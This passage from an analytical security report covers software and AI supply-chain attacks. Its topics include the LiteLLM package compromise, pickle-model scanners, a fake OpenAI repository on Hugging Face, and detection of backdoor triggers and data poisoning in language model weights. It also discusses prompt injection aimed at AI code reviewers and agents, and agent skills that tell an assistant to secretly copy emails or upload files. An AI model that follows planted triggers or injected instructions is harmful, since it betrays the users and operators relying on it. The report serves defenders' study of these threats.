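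The table simplifies the comparison with the source. Singh found that LiteLLM's public label for version 1.107.0 pointed to code marked as version 1.108.0. The release matched a later state of the code, apart from five edited files and the malicious folder. Four of the edits were harmless and also appear in LiteLLM's genuine releases. The fifth was a single line instructing the build tool to include the attacker's folder. The folder was missing from the source bundle on PyPI and appeared only in the ready-to-install files, so a scanner that read just the bundle would have had only that line as evidence.

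The start-up files were a stronger signal. Developers have little reason to make a gateway run code every time any Python program starts, and even less reason to hide that code in an encoded block. A scanner could have found both without any data on the project's history.

How much the sandbox result reveals depends on how carefully an analyst reads it. The malware sent the stolen data to a domain that used LiteLLM's name with a different ending, and a hurried analyst might take it for the company's own. But Park reports that the domain was registered on October 13, three days after the owner's token was stolen. A domain only eight days old is odd for an established project. Requests to GitHub from the other part of the malware would have looked ordinary.

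The provenance evidence did not expose the malicious version. LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" that version, and Cornelißen concludes that its signature and origin therefore looked correct. The signatures were genuine and came from the right pipeline, but the pipeline had built code from the wrong place. Since November, LiteLLM has signed its releases without a stored key, which removes one thing an attacker could steal. That would not have stopped this attack, because the attacker never needed to copy a signing key.

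LiteLLM's staff had chances to notice the attack before any outside scanner could. The attacker ran and deleted the credential-stealing jobs eleven days before the release. On the day of the release, at least half an hour passed between the changes to the release repository and the upload to PyPI. An automatic alert whenever anyone disables a repository's restrictions could have given staff that half-hour to respond, though it was the middle of the night in California, where the timestamps in Jensen and Wang's account suggest they work. The alert would have had to run outside the repository, because the attacker might otherwise have switched it off too.

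Somebody reported the release within 27 minutes of its publication. It stayed on PyPI for another 77 minutes, and the container images stayed up for nearly an hour after that because Jensen and Wang's colleagues had to wake the people with access. Most of the exposure therefore came after an outsider had recognised the attack. Letting trusted researchers have a release suspended immediately would have helped more than a faster scanner, although a mistaken report could then interrupt a harmless project.

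The quick report is also weak evidence of how accurate package scanners are in general. Accuracy also depends on how many harmless releases they flag and how many malicious ones they miss, and a single success can't establish either number.

### Packages written to mislead AI reviewers

Many developers and security firms now have a language model read new code and summarise anything suspicious. Attackers can target this model with prompt injection, just as they can target the shop's assistant. They can put text in a package's comments, documentation or test files to make the model report that the code is safe or overlook the malicious part.

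Nobody seems to know how often a package has changed a reviewer's verdict this way. Wes reports that Microsoft has seen attempts to inject prompts into AI tools that work on code repositories, and that Amazon expects packages to carry more such text. The public reports don't establish that North Korean groups have used such text to get a malicious package approved. Wes has only moderate-to-low confidence in any estimate of how common the method is, which seems about right given how little evidence there is.

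A reviewer that can act as well as read is a more serious problem. Wes cites a case, documented by Snyk, involving the coding assistant Cline. An attacker could write instructions in a public bug report that an AI agent with command-line access would read. This, a shared build cache and poorly contained credentials opened a path to an unauthorised release of Cline on npm. The agent's access was a way into the release process, so the attacker didn't need to convince anybody that a malicious package was safe.

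Wes therefore advises defenders to keep AI reviewers away from secrets and from any tool that can change or publish code. They should also treat a favourable AI summary as one signal among several. The older checks are useful because they don't depend on the model's output. They can identify a start-up file regardless of the comments around it, and a sandbox still records a connection to an unfamiliar domain.

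Scanners can also treat text addressed to an AI reviewer as a warning sign in itself. But many legitimate projects now include instructions for coding agents, such as how to run the tests, so flagging every such file would raise many false alarms. An instruction to ignore a particular file or to report that the package is safe is much harder to explain innocently. If the instruction is to ignore a file, an analyst should read that file first.

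## Screening model repositories and model files

Some model file formats can run code when loaded, though many developers think of model files as data. A model repository (the folder that holds a model on a site such as Hugging Face) can also contain ordinary scripts, so an analyst has to check the other files as well as the model.

### How loading a model can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out in order when it loads the file. Most instructions create plain values such as numbers and lists. Others import a function by name or call an imported function with values from the file.

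Machine-learning libraries use function calls stored in pickle files to rebuild a model's custom parts. But these calls can run almost any function that Python can reach, including os.system, which runs commands on the computer. If an attacker writes a file that calls os.system with a harmful command, the command runs while the model is loading. The rest of the file can still produce a working model, so the developer may notice nothing.

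Pickle is still common, though probably less so in new models. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9 percent of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3 percent of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The studies used different methods to identify pickle files, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Older models also stay in use long after developers have moved to safer formats.

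### What scanners look for

A model scanner reads a pickle file's instructions without running them and checks which functions the file would import. Some scanners, such as ModelScan, mainly use a denylist of forbidden functions, while Fickling uses an allowlist of permitted ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two.

A denylist contains only the functions that somebody thought to forbid, and Python's libraries offer many others. A file can also call a function that isn't on the list and use it to reach one that is. Kellas and colleagues built a model to test each gap, and both got past two leading scanners. Scanners also sometimes fail to read harmful instructions stored in an archive, because they open it differently from the machine-learning library. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) reports 133 ways of exploiting risky functions, 89 percent of which evaded the best scanner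 tested.

Allowlists avoid some of these gaps but flag many harmless models. Even a function that can be dangerous may have a legitimate use. For example, Python's getattr fetches a named part of an object. YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, uses it to rebuild the part of the model that detects objects. An attacker could use it to reach a forbidden function. A scanner that checks only the function's name can't distinguish between these uses.

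Scanning firms disagree about what to flag. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) explains that the company's scanner treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever the author intended, because attackers can disguise harmful code. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* describes a second stage that examines the code and tries to determine whether it is malicious. Protect AI's approach suits a company that can easily choose another model, but it is less helpful to an analyst looking for hostile parties, who would have to go through many harmless files.

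### How many models they flag, and how often they are wrong

Hugging Face runs several scanners, including the antivirus program ClamAV, which checks every file whenever somebody uploads a change, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. The site also shows results from outside firms, including VirusTotal. Plushcap's *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* reports that VirusTotal continuously scans more than 2.2 million public model and dataset repositories. VirusTotal (2025) has said it is adding PickleScan and ModelScan to its service, so two warnings about a file may come from the same tool.

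By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. These models could do something risky, but the number that are malicious is probably far smaller.

Qin and colleagues checked some of Hugging Face's own labels. Of 8,859 pickle files with a scan result, Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers examined all 21 by hand and found them harmless. Most were YOLO models that used getattr. The sample included only popular repositories that were still online, and Hugging Face may already have removed the malicious ones, so the result doesn't show that "unsafe" labels are always wrong. They didn't examine the "safe" and "caution" files by hand, so the study can't establish how many malicious files the labels missed.

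They then tested scanners on 959 harmless models and 92 malicious ones. DITTO is their own scanner.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns leave out files that a scanner couldn't read, which makes PickleScan look better than it was. Seven of the malicious files used packaging that none of the three older scanners could handle, so a developer who assumed that files without a scan result were safe would have loaded all seven.

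DITTO lets the machine-learning library open the file as usual, but intercepts the pickle instructions before they run. It traces the instructions with placeholders substituted for the risky calls, keeps only the steps connected to those calls, and uses a language model to judge whether they look like ordinary loading. This lets it recognise a harmless use of getattr. The result depends heavily on the language model. When the researchers switched to GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that did no real damage. It made no mistakes with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. An attacker could also try prompt injection against the language model, which the researchers have tested only preliminarily.

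Even DITTO's low error rate would create a lot of work on a large platform. If a million pickle files included 100 malicious ones, a scanner with the same rates would catch all 100 but also flag about 7,000 harmless files, which someone would still have to review.

### What safer formats prevent

Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 as an alternative to pickle. A safetensors file contains the model's weights but no instructions to import or call functions, so loading it doesn't run code from the file. Choosing safetensors for the shop's sorting model would remove the risk of hidden code reaching the rest of the server.

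Developers who need a pickle file can use a restricted loader, which blocks any function outside a short list. PyTorch now uses one by default. But in a sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4 percent contained a model this loader would reject. Some libraries turn off the restriction so that their models will load, which leaves their users relying on scanners again. PickleBall, the researchers' loader, builds a separate list of permitted functions for each library. It blocked every malicious model in their test and loaded 79.8 percent of the harmless ones.

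Safetensors protects only against code in the weights file. Many repositories keep an old pickle copy next to the safetensors version, and a developer can load the wrong one. The format also can't prevent planted behaviour, and it doesn't prove who published the weights. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that HiddenLayer, an AI-security firm, found a way to impersonate the automated service that converted models to safetensors. An attacker could have used this method to propose changes to other people's models under a trusted name.

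Nor does a safe weights file make the scripts around it safe. An attacker relied on one of those scripts in May 2026.

### The fake OpenAI model

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a downloadable model that finds and hides personal information in text. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a malicious imitation that the firm identified on May 7. The fake repository's description was almost an exact copy of OpenAI's and linked to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a start-up file on Windows or a script called loader.py on other systems.

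The script first printed fake training output as a decoy. Then a function presented as a file integrity check fetched a command from JSON Keeper, a public site for sharing text, and tried to run it in a hidden window. On Windows, the command started a chain of downloads that ended with a program for stealing browser passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, the command failed without showing an error.

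A pickle scanner wouldn't have helped because the attack didn't depend on the model file. An antivirus scan of the repository couldn't have found the password-stealing program either, because the attacker kept it on another server. The attacker could also change the command on JSON Keeper without editing the repository.

The checks for software packages would have worked better. The script contained an encoded web address, switched off the check that confirms a website's identity, and passed downloaded text to Windows as a command. A script for loading a privacy model has no good reason to do these things. The data-stealing program checked for signs that it was on a test machine, but HiddenLayer still observed it sending data out of a sandbox. A developer could also have avoided the problem by checking the account name, because OpenAI's genuine model was at openai/privacy-filter.

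### Fake popularity and six more repositories

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer concluded that the numbers were "almost certainly artificially inflated" to make the repository look trustworthy.

The best evidence for this is the names of the accounts that liked it. Of the 667 names, 504 consisted of a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 consisted of an adjective, a noun and four digits. The other 10 followed neither pattern. HiddenLayer's advisory doesn't compare these with the names of accounts that liked a genuine model, which would have been a useful check. Even so, it is hard to believe that 657 of 667 unconnected people would choose names in just two formats.

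The names are direct evidence only about the likes. Anyone can download a public model without an account, and a simple program can do it thousands of times. The 244,000 downloads therefore can't be used to estimate the number of victims, since a victim also had to run the files on a Windows computer. TechRadar's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* nevertheless reported that the malware had reached more than 240,000 computers, and Tech Jacks Solutions' *Silver Fox Deploys ValleyRAT via Fake OpenAI Model on Hugging Face* (2026) put the number at about 244,000 systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* repeated HiddenLayer's warning about the figures.

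HiddenLayer also found more malware through the suspicious accounts. Some of them followed an account called anthfu, which had uploaded six repositories on April 24. All six contained a malicious loader.py that worked almost exactly like the one in the fake OpenAI model and fetched its command from the same JSON Keeper address.

The shared followers alone would have been weak evidence, because a seller of fake accounts can have many customers. The shared command address is much stronger evidence, because whoever controlled the text there could decide what all seven repositories did to their victims. Someone else might have copied the script without changing the address, but they would then have been collecting victims for the original attacker. Five of the six repositories had "GGUF" in their names, which refers to another format that doesn't run code on loading. A developer who chose one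 for that reason could still have run the malicious script.

The six had been uploaded nearly two weeks before HiddenLayer issued its warning. If a scanner had flagged the address then, it could have recognised the fake OpenAI model as soon as it appeared.

### From a shared domain to a named group

HiddenLayer published its first alert without suggesting who was responsible. It later added a possible link to another campaign, and some reports then named a Chinese group as responsible on the basis of that link.

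The link depends on two internet domains. The fake OpenAI model downloaded its malware from the domain eth-fastscan. HiddenLayer reports that on April 26 the same domain had been offering a different program, which contacted a control server at the domain welovechinatown. Rizzo's *Sober Up! npm Typosquat Delivers Winos4.0 Implant via Multi-Stage PowerShell Dropper* had already connected that server to trevlo, a malicious npm package that imitated the web framework Express.js. Trevlo installed Winos 4.0, a remote-control program also known as ValleyRAT, which earlier reports had associated with the Chinese group Silver Fox.

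HiddenLayer called the two campaigns "possibly linked", which seems about right, but in the same sentence it said they were "likely part of a broader supply chain operation". These two estimates are inconsistent. Campaigns that belong to the same operation are linked, so a shared operation can't be more likely than a link.

Check Point Research's *Cracking ValleyRAT* (2025) found that the software for building ValleyRAT had been available on public GitHub pages since March 2025, and warned that the use of ValleyRAT could no longer easily be attributed to Silver Fox. The Hacker News (2026) still wrote that its use is "exclusively attributed" to Silver Fox, which was out of date by then. About 85 percent of the roughly 6,000 samples that Check Point found over a year came from the last six months. More groups using the program could explain that increase, but so could one group becoming busier.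 Rizzo also wrote that the tool alone could not support attribution. Tech Jacks Solutions still attributed the fake OpenAI model's malware to Silver Fox with "medium confidence".

Getting from the fake model to Silver Fox takes three steps, each with weaker evidence than the one before.

| Claim | Evidence | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker controlled all seven repositories | Nearly identical scripts and the same command address | Few, since a copycat would gain little |
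| The same attacker ran the trevlo campaign | A program on eth-fastscan contacted trevlo's control server | Two attackers using the same hosting or distribution service |
| That attacker was Silver Fox | Trevlo installed Winos 4.0 | Anyone using the public builder |

The timing gives the second claim some support. Somebody registered welovechinatown on April 21, five days before HiddenLayer's program appeared, so the domain probably hadn't passed from one criminal to another. The overlap is therefore good evidence of some connection, such as a shared operator, supplier or customer, but it can't show which. The name doesn't help either, because anybody could have chosen it, including somebody who wants to look Chinese.

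An analyst would need evidence of common control to show that one attacker ran both campaigns. Hosting companies might have records of the same person paying for or logging in to both servers. Hugging Face could compare the logins behind Open-OSS, anthfu and the fake accounts, then look for the same connections in npm's records for trevlo's publisher. The public registration details for welovechinatown are of little use, because Rizzo found that its owner had entered meaningless text and a disposable email address.

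Linking that attacker to Silver Fox would take something that other users of the public builder don't have, such as a private version of the malware or a server from an earlier Silver Fox intrusion that was still under the same control. Even a firm link wouldn't show whether the group was acting for itself or for a government. The stolen wallets and browser passwords don't settle that question, because they would have been just as useful to an ordinary password thief.

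## Testing model weights for planted behaviour

A model file in a safe format, with no accompanying scripts, can still cause harm because of what the model learned in training. Training adjusts the weights until the model's responses resemble those in the training examples. If some examples pair an unusual phrase (the trigger) with a harmful response, the model learns that pairing too. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the result as a learned conditional instruction, which does not appear as text or code in any file.

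Suppose the shop replaced one of its hosted models with a downloaded one that can call tools, and an attacker had trained that model to approve any refund if the customer's message contained a certain odd phrase. The developer could test it on thousands of old messages without noticing this behaviour. If the trigger occurs in a fraction p of messages, the chance that n randomly chosen messages all lack it is (1 − p)^n. For a trigger that occurs in one message in a million, 10,000 tests have a 99 percent chance of missing it, and an attacker can pick a phrase that no customer would write by accident. Guessing the phrase is also impractical, because language models split text into word pieces, often from a vocabulary of more than 32,000, which allows more than 30 billion trillion sequences of five pieces.

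Extra safety training may not remove planted behaviour. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) cites earlier experiments in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove it. One kind, which trained models on inputs designed to provoke bad responses, made the behaviour harder to detect.

### How few poisoned documents it takes

An attacker can plant behaviour in someone else's model by getting poisoned documents into its training data, much of which comes from the public web. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

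Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and generally gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random word pieces, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers then measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity (unpredictability) of the model's output, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

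The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. For the largest models, 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the training text. In fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on an attack that made a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests.

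Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and 250 documents might not be enough to teach a model a more complex one, such as approving fraudulent refunds. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the behaviour survives the safety training that companies normally give a model before release. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Even so, a model's size protects it much less than people had assumed. A reputable company could publish a poisoned model without knowing it, so finding planted behaviour doesn't show that the publisher put it there.

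### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion is one way to search, working backwards from a suspected harmful response. A program takes the model's weights and a target response, then keeps changing a candidate phrase to make that response more likely. This is practical for a model like the shop's message sorter, which has only a few labels, because the program can try each label as the target. A model that writes free text has far too many possible responses to try them all.

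BAIT, a recent detection tool, searches for the attacker's response instead of the trigger. It exploits the fact that each word piece in a planted response strongly predicts the next, and it uses a second language model to judge whether the recovered text looks suspicious. BAIT assumes that the attacker chose one fixed response. Another tool, ICLScan, tests how readily a model learns a dummy trigger from examples in its prompt, since poisoned models tend to do this more easily, but the analyst has to know what harmful behaviour to look for. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried both tools on models they had poisoned, BAIT detected between 43 and 92 percent of them, depending on the type of model, and ICLScan detected between 0 and 67 percent.

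*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an attack with two triggers, one in the developer's instructions and one in the user's message, and extra training to ensure that neither works alone. A trigger can also be a fact or a situation, such as the year being 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues recovered triggers of this kind in toy examples but failed in more realistic settings, even though they already knew what the planted behaviour was.

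### Reading internal activations

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. An analyst can record these for pairs of contrasting prompts and train a simple formula, called a probe, to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The probe then scores each new input. The analyst needs the model's weights and suitable pairs of prompts, but doesn't necessarily need to know the trigger.

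*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments on deliberately poisoned models in which probes reached an AUROC above 99 percent. This means a randomly chosen triggered case scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99 percent of the time. Some probes used generic pairs of prompts unrelated to the trigger.

A probe can only react to a trigger that is present, so it is more useful as an alarm in a running application than as a test of a newly downloaded model. False alarms also add up, as they do with file scanners. If 1 percent of normal messages set off the alarm, 1,000 normal messages a day would produce about ten false alarms.

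The method also works only if the planted behaviour produces activations the probe can recognise. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding a trigger to a harmful request made its activations resemble those of harmless requests, so a probe trained to spot harmful requests might miss one containing the trigger. An analyst also cannot count on finding a separate part of the model that handles only the trigger. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examined models whose trigger switched the output language, and found that the components handling the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally handle language.

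### Comparing with a trusted version

If a publisher presents a model as an exact copy of a well-known one, the analyst can compare the two files' hashes. The hashes would differ if even a handful of neurons had been changed, and comparing the weights would then show which weights were different. But many downloaded models are fine-tuned versions, and legitimate fine-tuning can change billions of weights, so the analyst has to work out which changes are suspicious.

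Fine-tuned weights can reveal part of the trigger for a planted behaviour, at least in small models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that reads the weights without running the model and ranks every word piece in its vocabulary as a possible part of the trigger. The top-ranked piece was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases. An attacker who knew about the method could avoid training the part of the model it reads and make other changes there instead. The method failed in all 16 cases with such an attacker. In eight of those cases the other changes were random noise, and the planted behaviour still worked in all eight.

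A comparison also relies on the trusted version being clean. If the original training data contained poisoned documents, both versions could contain the same planted behaviour, and comparing them would not reveal it.

### Microsoft's scanner for downloaded models

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft needs only the model's files, without a trusted version of the model or any knowledge of the trigger. It first gives the model the formatting marker that normally comes just before a user's message, then lets the model continue the text under 510 different settings for how it picks words. Language models can repeat parts of their training data, and the poisoned models were especially likely to repeat poisoned examples, often with the trigger included.

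The scanner then looks for strings of characters that recur in these outputs and cuts them into candidate triggers. It puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary questions and calculates a score:

score(x) = average over the questions of (γA + δE + ζD)

Here γ, δ and ζ are fixed weightings. The term A measures how strongly the candidate influences the model's processing of the question, E measures how unpredictable the answer is, and D measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer. A real trigger tends to make all three low. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores, tries them on ordinary prompts, and flags the model if any of them changes the output enough.

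The method detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed harmful response and five of six that had learned to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared it with BAIT and ICLScan on four types of model with a fixed response.

| Model type | Poisoned models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
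| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

An inexact version of a trigger can often set off the planted behaviour, so the scanner may need to recover only part of the trigger. In one type of model, a single word piece from the trigger worked about half the time. But an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

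These results are good, but 45 of the 47 poisoned models were the researchers' own, and 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the 13. The final step also needs a separate measure for each kind of harm. The researchers wrote one for fixed responses and another for insecure code, so somebody would have to write a new one to detect a model that approves fraudulent refunds.

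The scanner also fails if the model doesn't repeat its poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 freely generated texts related to the planted behaviour. The test used a single setting for picking words, so the full scanner might have done better. If an attacker edited a model's weights directly, the model might have no poisoned examples to repeat.

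### Why a clean result is not proof

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under certain assumptions, no practical test can detect some kinds of planted behaviour. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to get an application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

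Their first result applies when the bank can submit applications and see the decisions but can't look inside the model. The company adds a check for a digital signature hidden in the application. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one application that the altered model treats differently from the original. This works for any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) if secure digital signatures exist.

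The other result applies even if the bank has all the weights and the training data. The company follows the agreed training method but secretly manipulates the random numbers it uses. To distinguish the altered model from a clean one, the bank would have to solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are too hard for any efficient program. The proof covers two simple kinds of classifier, those based on random Fourier features and neural networks with a single hidden layer, but not today's large language models.

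Scanning is still worthwhile because many attackers will probably use ordinary data poisoning, which Goldwasser and colleagues thought would probably be detectable. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) has since proved a related result for attacks in which the secret rule for what counts as a trigger enters the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. The training process must have been able to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could repeat the process and learn it too. In practice, the defender may not have any examples, and an attacker who publishes their own model can write the rule directly into the weights instead.

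A positive result is much stronger evidence than a negative one, because anyone with the model can check whether a trigger found by a scanner works. If the scanner finds nothing, the model may still contain one, so the developer still has to limit what the model can do, for example by enforcing a refund cap outside the model.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

Many of the best downloadable models come from Chinese companies, which raises the question of whether any contain behaviour that serves the Chinese government. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is one of the few public tests relevant to this question. The US security firm ran the downloadable version of DeepSeek-R1 itself, so filters on DeepSeek's website or app could not affect the results.

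CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks and combined them with 121 descriptions of who the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. It ran each combination five times, giving 30,250 answers per model, and had another language model rate the security of the code. A human checked 85 of the ratings and found that the rater identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 percent of its answers when the prompt had no added description, and in 27.2 percent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent, though 43 percent is more accurate. Each description produced 250 answers, so about 68 were vulnerable instead of about 48. With 121 descriptions, one gap of that size could be a coincidence. But CrowdStrike also found significantly worse code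 when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and chance is a poor explanation for that pattern.

DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases. It sometimes worked out a detailed plan in its reasoning and then declined to answer. CrowdStrike thinks it is unlikely that the model was deliberately trained to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have taught it to associate these groups with negative things, which affected its code.

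### What US government tests found

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, that DeepSeek model also complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

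CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives more often than American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives rates for DeepSeek V3.1 of 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese, against 2 to 3 percent for the American models. The difference between languages was larger for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI found that its answers agreed with about 26 percent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English.

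CAISI's work has a political purpose as well as a technical one. The Commerce Secretary used the DeepSeek results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". MeriTalk quotes CAISI's warning that its measurements have methodological limitations. CAISI's findings are also mixed. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of the public hijacking attacks CAISI tried worked on that Chinese model. The assessment covers abilities, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, but not planted behaviour, so it can't rule out a hidden trigger.

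### Sabotage, censorship or weakness

A harmful result from a foreign model can have at least three explanations, and a single test score rarely distinguishes between them.

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate sabotage | The same exploitable flaw appears for chosen targets | Training examples that pair those targets with flawed code, or the developer's internal records |
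| Censorship training | Refusals and poor answers on topics that Chinese authorities restrict | The effect is absent from a version saved before the political training |
| Plain weakness | Similar failures whatever the topic | Equally capable models from elsewhere fail as often |

CrowdStrike's results fit censorship training best. The affected topics are ones that Chinese authorities restrict, and the model refused some requests openly, which a saboteur would probably avoid. The flaws also varied, and one answer for a Tibetan financial institution wasn't valid code, so it would have been of little use to an attacker. A researcher could test this explanation by retraining DeepSeek-R1 to answer political questions freely and then repeating the coding tasks. If the gap disappeared, that would be good evidence for the explanation.

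The hijacking results look more like ordinary weakness than planted behaviour, since the attacks had nothing to do with Chinese politics and GLM-5.2 resisted them. A developer could still deliberately leave a model easy to hijack, and the scores alone can't rule that out.

Evidence of sabotage would have to be more specific, such as a trigger that reliably produces the same hidden flaw. Even then, an analyst would need training records to show whether the developer had planted the flaw, because an outsider could have slipped poisoned documents into the training data.

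## Screening agent skills and tool servers

A skill can do harm without containing any code. Suppose the shop's refund skill included an extra instruction to send a copy of every refund to an outside address "for accounting". The assistant would treat the instruction as part of its job and use its access to the shop's orders and messages to carry it out. A scanner built for software packages looks for suspicious code, so it would miss the instruction.

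*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real email skill that did much the same. Its instructions told the agent to add a hidden recipient to every message without telling the user. Anyone who read those instructions would have seen the problem, but often only the agent reads a skill's instructions.

Defences against prompt injection mostly deal with untrusted data, so they don't help much against malicious skills. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) point out in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* that a skill consists of instructions the agent is supposed to follow, so a harmful line can look just like the legitimate ones around it.

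An attacker can also split an attack between a skill's instructions and its code. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) describes a skill for editing PowerPoint presentations. Its instructions told the agent to run a "backup" script after each edit, and the script uploaded the presentation to an outside server. Many legitimate skills make backups or upload files, so a scanner has to analyze the instructions and the script together to detect the theft. The server's name contained "skillject", which is also the name of a research project on attacking agents through skills, so the skill may have been a researcher's test. A scanner should flag it either way, but an analyst shouldn't treat it as evidence of a criminal campaign.

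### The ClawHavoc campaign

ClawHub is the skill market for the OpenClaw agent. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish there, according to VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security firm Koi Security audited 2,857 skills on the market and found 341 malicious ones. Of these, 335 listed a fake prerequisite, and anyone who followed the setup instructions installed Atomic Stealer, which steals passwords and other data from Macs. Koi named this group of skills ClawHavoc.

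*Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) quotes Koi as saying that the 335 skills came from "what appears to be a single campaign". The caution was sensible, because unconnected criminals can copy the same trick or use the same password stealer. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, gives a better reason for grouping the skills, which is that they typically fetched their malware from one server. A shared address also linked the fake OpenAI model to six other repositories. Unit 42 treats separately a smaller set of skills that didn't use the server and stole cryptocurrency keys through the messaging service Telegram.

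Etteib and colleagues also group skills by shared infrastructure. They look for seemingly unrelated publishers whose skills contact the same live domain, ignoring placeholder addresses that appear in many tutorials. Publisher accounts are weaker evidence because one person can register several, but they can still narrow the search. Zhao and colleagues later confirmed 627 malicious skills on ClawHub and found that two accounts had published 552 of them.

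Two skills from May 2026 are harder to attribute. They posed as assistants for the trading site TradingView and used the ClawHavoc trick almost unchanged, but with a new server and a different password stealer. Unit 42 lists them under ClawHavoc's payload, although it found that their payload differs. The published evidence doesn't show whether the original attackers changed their tools or somebody copied them.

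The size of the campaign depends on whether one counts uploads or distinct skills. By February 16, Koi Security (2026) had raised its total to 824 malicious skills, on a market that had grown to more than 10,700. VPN Central reports 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts. Both figures count uploads, many of which were copies. *MalSkills* reports 597 malicious skills recovered from ClawHub's archive, of which only 100 remained after duplicates were removed.

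### What the market changed

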